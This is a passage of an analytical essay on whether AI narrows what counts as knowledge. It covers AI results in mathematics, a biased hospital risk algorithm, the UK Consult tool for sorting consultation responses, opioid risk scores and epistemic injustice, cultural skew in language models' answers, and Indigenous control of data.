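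### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics helps distinguish between these explanations because it does not rely on measurements. If AI succeeded only where scientists had collected large observational datasets, it should do badly in mathematics.

AI did extremely well in mathematics in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. This conjecture says that if polynomial formulas move every point of a space and change volumes by the same factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse the move.

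The counterexample was hard to find but easy to check. A mathematician only has to confirm that the factor is the same everywhere and that the formulas send two different points to the same place, which makes the move impossible to reverse. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

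AI has done more than find counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. A long proof takes much more work to check than a counterexample, but mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

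Mathematics is not entirely data-poor, since language models learn from a vast number of published proofs and textbooks. But checking answers can also produce data. A program can attempt a problem thousands of times while a checker marks each attempt, and the developers can then train the program on its correct attempts. Recorded answers in a dataset can also serve as the check. The protein-folding programs learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out, which the developers used to measure the error in each prediction. In both cases, AI needs an easy and reliable way to check its answers.

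This account fits the poverty programs better than one based on the amount of data. The same number of satellite images of a village is available whether a researcher is studying its assets, its income or how its people understand their own poverty. Yet most programs estimate assets, which surveys have recorded and the images predict well.

Even a reliable test may measure the wrong thing. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harmed mathematics because the real goal is understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was settled with the help of AI that November. Generations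 of mathematicians had developed new ideas while failing to prove it.

The medallists have a stake in this, because they earned their reputations partly by solving such problems. They are also unusually well placed to say what mathematicians gain from attempting them. But a solution need not displace understanding. Tao wrote his "digestion" to explain the counterexample, and his explanation depended on having the counterexample first. The medallists' objection is strong when nobody takes the time to explain an AI proof, because mathematicians then know that the proof is correct but may have learned little else.

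Their declaration is also better evidence of what companies reward than of what mathematicians study. The count of 100 problems doesn't show what mathematicians study either, because djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. It shows that AI has succeeded on problems that already had plenty of attention. Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians now spend less time on obscure problems, and it is getting harder to do so in the way Hao and colleagues did. Their comparison needs a large group of papers written without AI, but about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

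The two explanations suggest different remedies. If AI favours topics with plentiful data, governments can pay for new instruments and fieldwork in neglected areas, as Hao and colleagues recommend. This should help research on the origins of natural phenomena or the caesium in Cumbrian peat, where a new measurement can show that a prediction was wrong. It would do much less for research that interprets what people mean. Even if a funder paid for 10,000 more interviews about dementia care, developers would still have no easy way to tell a perceptive reading of them from a merely fluent one. They would probably train and test their systems on something they could score, such as agreement with a human coder, and researchers who wanted quick results would have a reason to ask questions that suited those systems.

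## Whether AI changes what counts as evidence in public policy

Governments and medical bodies ranked types of evidence long before they used AI, and they usually ranked qualitative research low. Evidence that a ministry trusts numbers more than interviews is therefore weak support on its own for the critics' fifth premise. The critics also have to show that AI strengthens this preference or extends it to decisions it did not affect before.

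### Rankings older than AI

In 1979 a Canadian task force on routine health check-ups graded evidence by how researchers had obtained it. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, came first, and the opinions of respected authorities came last. Later rankings put meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, at the top. *Preventing Crime* (1997), a report to the US Congress by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues, applied a similar idea to social policy. It scored studies from 1, for a bare correlation between a programme and crime, to 5, for random assignment.

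These scales rank evidence only on whether a treatment or programme has an effect. A study of why parents refuse a vaccine answers a different question, but officials who apply the scale to everything will treat it as weak evidence. In 2016 Trisha Greenhalgh and more than 70 other academics protested in an open letter to the BMJ, a leading medical journal, which had told researchers that qualitative studies were "an extremely low priority", partly because other papers cited them less.

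Simon Lewin and colleagues described GRADE-CERQual, a tool for rating confidence in qualitative findings, in *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions* (2015). When a review of interview studies finds, for example, that women avoid a clinic because the staff scold them, the reviewers start with high confidence in the finding. They lower it if the studies have serious flaws, some of the interviews don't fit the finding, the material is thin, or the interviews took place somewhere very different from where the guideline will apply. The last check makes context part of the grade. But the tool helps only when a panel meets to weigh the evidence and somebody has paid for a review of the interviews.

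Officials can also ignore practical knowledge without AI. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed lower-risk offenders to 21 private companies and tied their pay to reoffending rates, over the objections of probation staff. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute a change in them to one company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22 per cent more offences on average. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

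Data-driven AI fits poorly into the old rankings of evidence. A program that predicts who will reoffend finds correlations, which get the lowest score on Sherman's scale as evidence that an intervention works. The social scientist Emma Uprichard objects that analysts of big data borrow methods suited to atoms or engine turbulence, and that these methods leave out history, culture and meaning. She wants explanations that adequately account for both cause and meaning. A supporter of trials could share her demand for causal explanation.

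AI gives evidence a different route into government. Trial results go to a minister or a guideline panel, who can consider them alongside interviews, whereas a predictive score goes straight to the hospital or caseworker and affects one person at a time. If a hospital buys a program that already contains a definition of need, no panel has to meet, so nobody has an occasion to bring up what patients said.

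### A proxy for medical need

American hospitals used such a program to choose patients for extra help, such as nursing and appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent of risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors could consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

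The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and distrust between Black patients and the health system, as reasons. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic help, they had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses. Removing that gap would have raised their share of the automatic places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

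Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own versions of the program, changing only the label, the quantity the program learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those with the highest scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84 per cent.

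The critics can point out that cost was a convenient proxy, already in the records, and that it left out why some sick people don't get treatment. Data on more patients of the same kind would not have helped, because the program already predicted cost well and cost was the wrong target. Their opponents can answer that researchers found the fault by counting, without an ethnography, and that a better label corrected most of it. Doctors, who could use what they knew about their patients, made up for only a small part of the bias.

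The opponents have the stronger argument about repair, but an audit like this needs a second measure to compare with the first. Here the same records listed illnesses as well as bills. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so that measure is also imperfect and the audit may have understated the gap. Someone also had to suspect that the label was flawed. To explain the flaw, Obermeyer and colleagues drew on research into how Black patients experience American medicine, which the billing records did not contain.

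The study had practical effects. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary made the program, within days of publication. In 2021 Obermeyer and several colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations to write down what a program ought to predict and compare it with what it does predict. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. But the rule's specific duty to look for risky tools covers only those that use characteristics such as race as an input. The program in the study did not, so a hospital could fulfil that duty without examining the program's label.

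### Ticket sales and the case for numbers

Policymakers often have no second measure to check the first against. Nguyen describes in Issues in Science and Technology how the US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by how many traffickers they convicted. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would seem to be doing worse. An audit could not easily detect this error, because trafficking itself is hard to count.

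Another of his examples, from the sociologist Jennifer Lena, shows why people choose such measures anyway. Judging which art projects deserve public money requires knowing the art form well, and an expert on jazz may be no use on video games. But the people who know a field well also tend to know one another. When Congress became worried about nepotism and corruption at the National Endowment for the Arts, it imposed ticket sales as a measure, which anyone could understand. Popularity is a poor guide to artistic merit, but it is harder for an official to inflate a friend's ticket sales than to praise the friend's work.

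Nguyen accepts that public metrics are a powerful way to fight bias and corruption, and that trusting local experts can allow corruption. The case for metrics is stronger than this, because discretion can hide bias as well as create it. Obermeyer and colleagues could test the hospital program because it applied one rule to everyone. A funding panel that favours its friends has no written rule to test, and each decision may look reasonable on its own. Discretion also does not reliably help the people whom a formula treats badly. It narrowed a racial gap in the Allegheny child welfare study, but many of the judges in the bail study did worse than the formula.

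Congress could instead have dealt with favouritism by making panellists declare their ties to applicants and publish their reasons. That would have checked the experts while still using their knowledge, but it would have been slower and harder to explain to voters. Data-driven AI makes the simpler choice more tempting, because a program can learn to predict ticket sales from past records but has no comparable record of merit.

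### Software that sorts the public's answers

Governments are also using AI to take in more qualitative evidence. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample of the answers, draw up a list of themes, then read everything and assign themes to each answer. The Incubator for AI, a team within government, built a tool called Consult to do much of this. It proposes themes from all the answers, officials approve or change the list, and a language model then assigns them to each answer.

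The software has an advantage at the first step. If one respondent in 1,000 makes a particular point, a random sample of 200 answers has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. A program that processes every answer could pick it up.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of the Consult software on a live consultation, about Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned to each answer and changed them where they disagreed. They left the themes unchanged for 60 per cent of the answers, and Consult's average F1 score against their final choices was 0.76. The ranking of themes by frequency hardly changed. The median check took 23 seconds.

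Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a two-phase evaluation of a larger consultation, on disability benefits, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked each of 17,000 answers, which showed how far people disagree with one another. One reviewer then checked each of the other 70,738.

| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, one reviewer or group against another |
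|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But in the benefits evaluation, reviewers began with the software's choices and amended them, which favours the software. Suppose two reviewers each change the software's choices on 20 of 100 answers, and no answer is changed by both. Each reviewer agrees with the software on 80 answers but with the other reviewer on only 60. The software would appear to outperform the reviewers even if every change they made was an improvement. A fairer test would have people assign themes without seeing the software's choices.

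The results for answers submitted through a campaign website are a reason for caution. When two people checked each answer, Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, close to the reviewers' agreement with each other (0.48). In the next phase, when one person checked each answer, the score was 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but does not explain the increase. Officials may have improved the themes between phases, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw.

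The government has still moved quickly. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. By July 2026 departments were joining a waiting list for the tool, which is due to be offered across government in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). Highways Magazine reports that the Department for Transport has developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute and expects it to save up to £4 million a year.

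### Points that few people make

Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, fears that AI summaries will miss nuance, overlook expertise and flatten disagreement. In *Rewiring the State for public voice* (2026), she adds that people in the disenfranchised communities she works with find it uncaring when AI "reads" their answers, and trust the process less. She gives no measurements, but the evaluations did not examine respondents' trust.

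Some evidence on missed views comes from Scotland, where Consult applied the label "Other", for a reason outside the list of themes, 47 times and reviewers applied it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they were replacing a label saying the person had given no reason. Makinson and colleagues found that some of these changes were mistakes, or a way to mark a negative answer. Reviewers who went back to the answers often found the point in the software's original long list of themes, so many of these points were lost when the software and officials condensed the list.

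For the benefits consultation, officials worked from the long list. Reviewers then marked only 4.5 per cent of answers as fitting none of the themes. The Incubator takes this as a sign that the list was complete enough, but it still amounts to about 3,200 answers. The test of rankings also left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, so on a question with 5,000 answers it ignored any point made by fewer than 250 people. F1 includes rare themes but gives them little weight. If Consult missed every example of a theme that occurs in one answer in 100, the average score would fall by at most 0.01.

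The Incubator also checked for bias and found that Consult did about equally well with answers from people who did and did not report a disability. It did not compare results by ethnicity, age, first language or kind of disability, so the check can't show whether Consult did worse with answers from people with an unusual condition.

The frequency of a point in consultation responses is a doubtful guide to its importance, because a consultation is not a vote. The warning that Cumbrian sheep would lose condition behind fences would have been just as useful from one farmer as from 500. Frequency is also easy to fake. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Social Care judged that bots had produced 77 per cent of almost 120,000 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. Nearly all of the bot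 responses opposed restrictions on vapes. The department excluded them, but a tool that only counted themes would have reported widespread public opposition.

### Who has to read and answer

Officials can use the same software under very different rules. In Scotland, officials checked the themes of each answer. In the water review, Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own format. Consult helped sort the written answers of people who filled in the questionnaire. The software did not require this division, which gave organisations a closer reading than most members of the public.

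Sorting the replies well did not guarantee an answer either, because it could not reopen questions the government had ruled out. Of the 361 people who wrote in their own priority for the water system, 19 per cent mentioned nationalisation, more than any other theme, but the government had already told the commission to work within the privatised system. In the benefits consultation, Disability Rights UK complained in *DWP launches entirely bogus Green Paper consultation* that ministers had refused to ask about the changes that mattered most to claimants, such as a stricter test for a disability payment.

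Under the Gunning principles, which English courts use to judge whether a consultation was fair, a public body must consult while its plans are still taking shape, give people enough information and time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. A table of themes may help officials consider the responses, but they could have one without considering any of the arguments in it.

These principles apply only if a consultation takes place. In September 2026 three senior ministers told their colleagues that there is no general duty to consult. The UK government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026) limits formal consultation to cases where a statute requires it, where skipping it would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good reason for it. An AI tool had found about 7,000 statutory duties to consult, and the ministers plan to repeal many of them. Their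 case for consulting less has some substance. The UK government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* says that repeated consultations delayed the addition of folic acid to flour for seven years, although the responses were overwhelmingly positive.

The ministers promise more direct public participation instead, which could suit contextual knowledge better than a form does, since a farmer in a meeting can answer a question that no official thought to put on paper. But Tennison warns that such exercises can be just as much for show, and wants an independent, published evaluation of each one. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *Policy Squared?*, doubts that the proposals will change the legal duty much. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that the government should not judge its reforms by how much time they save on consultation, which would be another convenient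 proxy.

Nobody seems to have measured whether written evidence changes British policy more or less often since Consult arrived, so the fifth premise remains unproven here. In the cases above, rules and officials' choices explain more than the technology does. A manufacturer chose cost as the label, and nobody had to ask patients. Congress chose ticket sales without any AI. Officials decided whose submissions a person would read in full. The technology matters most when a choice is hidden in software, as the cost label was, because people can't challenge a choice they don't know about.

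A modest rule for consultations would require an official to read and reply to every substantive point that fits no theme. At two minutes each, one person could read the 3,200 or so unmatched answers in the benefits evaluation in about three weeks. But reviewers had to find those answers. The Incubator had not given Consult a "none of the above" option, so an official would not know which of the unchecked answers to read.

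## Whose knowledge is missing

The critics' sixth premise is that the loss of knowledge mainly harms people and fields that already had little influence. Most writers who call this an injustice take their terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

### Two ways of wronging a knower

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, and Fricker described two forms of it. In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about her identity, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In hermeneutical injustice, people who have had little say in shaping their society's concepts cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because the concepts they need are missing. Before doctors recognised postnatal depression, many mothers who had it thought they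 were failing at motherhood.

In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) extended the idea of epistemic injustice to software that lowers people's standing as knowers. They added that not every harm of this kind is unjust.

### A score against a patient's word

US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. More than 20 states include NarxCare in theirs, a Bamboo Health product that scores each patient's risk from opioids. In July 2020 a hospital discharged Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis, while she was still unwell, and remarked on "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist stopped treating her and pharmacies turned her away. She had never misused drugs. She worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had probably raised the score, but found no way to correct the record.

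Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, so a patient with a high score loses credibility before she speaks. Bamboo Health says that nobody should deny a patient medicine because of the score alone. But doctors risk their licences if the authorities label them overprescribers. One doctor told interviewers that he kept the database report secret from patients as much as possible, and patients can't dispute a score they don't know about.

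Pozzi (2023) also argues for hermeneutical injustice in a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores*, because the software gives "high risk" a meaning of its own that neither doctor nor patient can inspect or amend. This argument is less convincing, since Kathryn understood her situation and could explain it in ordinary words. She lacked anyone with the power to act on her explanation, which fits testimonial injustice better.

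### Whether a formula can commit an injustice

*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* quotes Fricker's original definition of testimonial injustice, which requires "identity prejudice in the hearer". A formula that counts pharmacies isn't prejudiced against women, and a doctor who defers to it may not be either. Pozzi replies that the injustice becomes structural when an institution excludes people's testimony without anyone deciding to. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, suggests that prejudice isn't necessary for this kind of harm. Kathryn's complaint is just as serious whether or not it counts as testimonial injustice.

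The accuracy of the score matters more. *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* points out that a doctor who rightly doubts a patient does not commit testimonial injustice, and Pozzi agrees that doctors need not accept every account without question. A bare denial is weak evidence, since people who misuse opioids also deny it. But a call to the vet would have settled the question about the pets.

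In 2023 Bamboo Health published a description of its method, a simple statistical formula that uses the number of prescribers and pharmacies and the size of the doses. Pozzi's papers list more inputs, including criminal history and past sexual abuse. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The company reported a precision of 0.75, but the best rebuilt model reached 0.32, so about two in three of the patients it flagged were false alarms.

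The company's figure could still be right, because its formula predicted deaths from overdose, while the rebuilt models predicted treatment for addiction or a recorded opioid-related harm. The company may also use steps it hasn't published. But nobody outside the company can tell whether doctors should rely on the score as much as they do.

In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns objects that doctors also discount patients because of sex or race, and that doctors' biases are harder to examine than a well-built model's. The audit of the hospital program that used cost as a proxy for need supports this. Burns concedes that current opioid scores may not be good enough.

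Pozzi's best answer is that a shared score can repeat the same mistake with every doctor. A patient turned away by one prejudiced doctor may find a fairer one. Suppose each doctor has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly refusing her, independently of the others. The chance that three in a row refuse is 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three rely on the same mistaken score, it could be close to 100 per cent. Real doctors share prejudices, so the true gap is smaller, but a shared score removes much of the protection of a second opinion.

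Burns's argument supports publishing the formula and testing it. Pozzi's supports giving patients a way to correct it. Bamboo Health could do both.

### The languages of the web

Kathryn's opioid score was based on a misreading of her data, but many other people leave little data for a program to use. English accounts for more than 40 per cent of the pages in recent archives of Common Crawl, the main source of training text. Hindi, with about 600 million speakers, accounts for roughly 0.2 per cent. Dolma's developers kept only pages that a filter classed as mainly English.

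Even if Hindi made up only 0.2 per cent of a collection as large as Dolma, that would be six billion tokens, the equivalent of 60,000 long books. Most languages have far less text. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages by the digital data available and put nearly nine in ten in the lowest class, which has almost none.

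In *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur* (2026), a French article on higher education, Tali Otmani argues that scholars who write in less common languages or use qualitative methods will also lose out when AI helps to judge their work. This is plausible, but it is based more on research into biases in AI judges than on evidence that such scholars have been rejected.

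### Whose answers the models give

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested whether the skew in the text shows up in a model's answers. They asked an OpenAI model, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5, questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as religion, trust and politics. They asked each question 1,000 times and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

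They also had a measure of cultural distance from the United States for 49 nations. The greater a nation's distance, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In another test, the model had to pick the two most closely related words from sets such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". It tended to pair words by category (hair and beard), as people in the Netherlands and Finland do, while people in many other societies more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo).

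GPT-3.5 is now old, and Atari and colleagues didn't ask it to answer for any particular country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to answer for 40 countries. The models usually placed a country's values close to the latest survey results. But their answers were several years out of date, and they rarely reproduced a change in the direction a country's values were moving.

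How people ask a model also affects how closely its answers match real ones. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the gap between each model's answers and the real survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With a plain question in English, the gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much other ways of asking reduced it.

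| Model | Asked in the local language | Told to answer as a person from the country | Told to predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did slightly worse when the question was in the local language, so a Kenyan or Colombian can't count on a chatbot to reflect local views just because she uses it in her own language. The best method closed only about a fifth of the gap, but no method could have closed all of it, because each model gave a single answer to questions that people in the same country answer differently.

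The old skew also persists when people ask AI for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' responses to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The models' responses were more individualist than those of the people surveyed, most of all for Nigeria, but less individualist for Japan, which the paper attributes to a stereotype of traditional Japan. These results call for some caution, because *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can shift models' answers to such questions.

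So newer models contain more information about other countries than their ordinary answers suggest. But survey averages are a poor measure of local knowledge. A model could predict how many Ethiopians trust their neighbours and still be unable to describe how Ethiopian farmers store seed. The ethnographic test, in which models did worse on texts from Oceania, is closer to the critics' concern.

### Simulated people

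Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey participants. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied how this affects identity groups. They recruited 3,200 people and used 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, answered from the perspective of each identity.

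They expected the models to sound like outsiders, because web pages rarely state who wrote them, and a sighted person may well have written a page that mentions blindness. This happened for some groups. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border. On the question of what life is like for the group, answers for people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons, and answers for non-binary people were in 16. But the highest count, 23 of 24, was for white people. Outsiders' views seem to dominate when outsiders do most of the talking about a group, whether or not the group is marginalised.

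The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five possible positions. Asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the pain of having one's pronouns ignored, while a real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". Making the models' word choices more random didn't help enough, and GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

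Wang and colleagues blame the training method, which rewards models for predicting likely text, and expect newer models to have the same problem. The mathematics doesn't support this explanation. Suppose 70 per cent of people answer yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average training penalty of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7, and it rises to 1.39 for a model that nearly always answers yes, with q at 0.99. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for matching the spread of answers. The loss of variety more probably comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which all four models had received. Developers could change that training, so the result supports the moderate version of the critics' claim.

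Newer tests mostly confirm the finding. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated people kept only about 24 per cent of the variance in real survey answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) is an exception. Its language models kept about 85 per cent, while a conventional statistical model predicting the same answers kept 72 per cent.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that models also exaggerate how much identity matters. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulations it explained up to 67 per cent, and the larger models did no better than the smallest. Flattening the differences within groups produces some of this effect by itself. If the variance is 0.015 between political groups and 0.985 within them, politics explains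 1.5 per cent of the total. If a model reduces the variance within groups to 0.015 and changes nothing else, politics explains half. The models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

Flattening therefore affects almost everybody, which makes the sixth premise harder to defend. Wang and colleagues reply that it does more harm to groups whom others already portray as all alike. That is a good reason to worry about flattening, but they measured the flattening and not the harm.

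### Indigenous and oral knowledge

Wang and colleagues also point out that web text leaves out cultures that prefer speech to writing. Collecting more text won't fully solve this, because oral traditions include rules about their use. Many Navajo families, for example, tell Coyote stories only in winter. If a transcript is on a website, people who have no relationship with the teller can read it in July. Even if the transcript is accurate, the people responsible for the story can no longer decide when others encounter it or who those others are.

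In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published the CARE principles for such cases:

- Collective benefit: the people whom the data concern should gain from their use.
- Authority to control: those people decide who may collect and use the data.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data must show how their use supports the people's self-determination.
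- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses.

The CARE principles complement the FAIR principles, which scientists follow to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under CARE, a community can decide that outsiders shouldn't use its data.

In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) tried to apply these ideas to academic writing about the Canadian Arctic. Inuit partners told them that control over knowledge includes control over how others portray the people who hold it. The partners also wanted credit for individuals, such as an Elder who coins a word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. The partners and researchers began at a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay in January 2024 and worked out a list of nine kinds of knowledge over almost two years. One of the nine groups climate change with respect, seasonality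 and continual planning, whereas a biologist would probably put it under the environment.

Azin and colleagues then searched 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, with three kinds of language software. One looked for names of people, places and organisations, and a specialist accepted 95 per cent of the names they checked. Another looked for passages that fitted the partners' categories, which include whether a text presents a community as contributing knowledge or only as affected by events. Three specialists checked 105 of these passages and thought 82 would be useful to the community, but only 68 were in the right category.

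These figures measure how much of what the software found was right, not how much it missed. Academics who work closely with Indigenous communities judged the results, and the community itself will review them next. A language model that extracted further details also invented some connections. For now, the framework is more useful for finding and questioning what outsiders have written than as a record of Inuit knowledge. It deliberately leaves out sacred knowledge and anything unpublished.

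### Leaving it out or taking it in

Suppose an Elder knows the valley where muskoxen shelter in the worst winters. If no database records this, a planner using AI may route a road through the valley. But a public record would let hunters from elsewhere find the herd. It might also omit that the animals use the valley only when ice covers the grass elsewhere, so the planner might protect the valley in the wrong years.

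The community could refuse to share the information. This keeps control with the Elder, but a planner may take a blank on the map to mean that there are no animals. Refusal also doesn't keep a subject out of AI systems if outsiders have already written about it, because the model will repeat their version. Refusal works better if the database records it. The people who run the database could mark the whole district as a place where local people hold relevant knowledge and the planner must ask them. This would reveal nothing about the valley, but it would help only if the law or the ministry required the planner to ask.

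Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, wrote its own licence to control the use of its Māori-language recordings and turned down companies that wanted to buy them. Such licences protect material only if they are enforced. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids unauthorised data mining, but someone still took its material, and the project had to demand that AI repositories delete it. Deleting a file from a repository doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it.

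Communities can also run their own systems. In 2018 Te Hiku collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days from some 2,500 volunteers and used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori. Te Hiku reports that the software is now about 92 per cent accurate. This is good evidence that a small organisation can build a narrow tool and keep control of the data. A general chatbot needs far more text than any small language has, so a community that wants one has to adapt a large company's model and will inherit much of how that model represents the world.

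All of these methods would require the planner to speak to someone before using the Elder's knowledge. That is a disadvantage for the planner, but the conversation is also how he would learn the condition about the ice.

### What cheaper transcription could change

Few institutions have ever listened properly to everybody, but critics tend to compare AI with a world in which they did. Linguists often need dozens of hours to transcribe one hour of speech in a little-documented language, and many recordings therefore sit in archives that hardly anyone can search. An official who speaks only English has never been able to read a letter in Inuinnaqtun. Even a rough AI transcript or translation may be the first version of someone's testimony that officials can understand.

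Speech recognition is spreading to small languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of them. If errors fell at random, software that got one character in ten wrong would get every letter of a five-letter word right only 59 per cent of the time. A fluent speaker would still have to correct the transcript, but that should be quicker than transcribing from scratch.

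The gains will be uneven, because the software is usually weakest for languages with the fewest recordings. Errors are also harder to spot in a translation than in a transcript, because a wrong translation can still be fluent English, and the official who depends on it is least able to notice. A ministry could reduce this risk by paying speakers of the language to check translations before officials rely on them.

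Transcription can also help people who don't want institutions to see more. Te Hiku can use its software to make old broadcasts by Māori elders searchable for their descendants, and keep the transcripts to itself.
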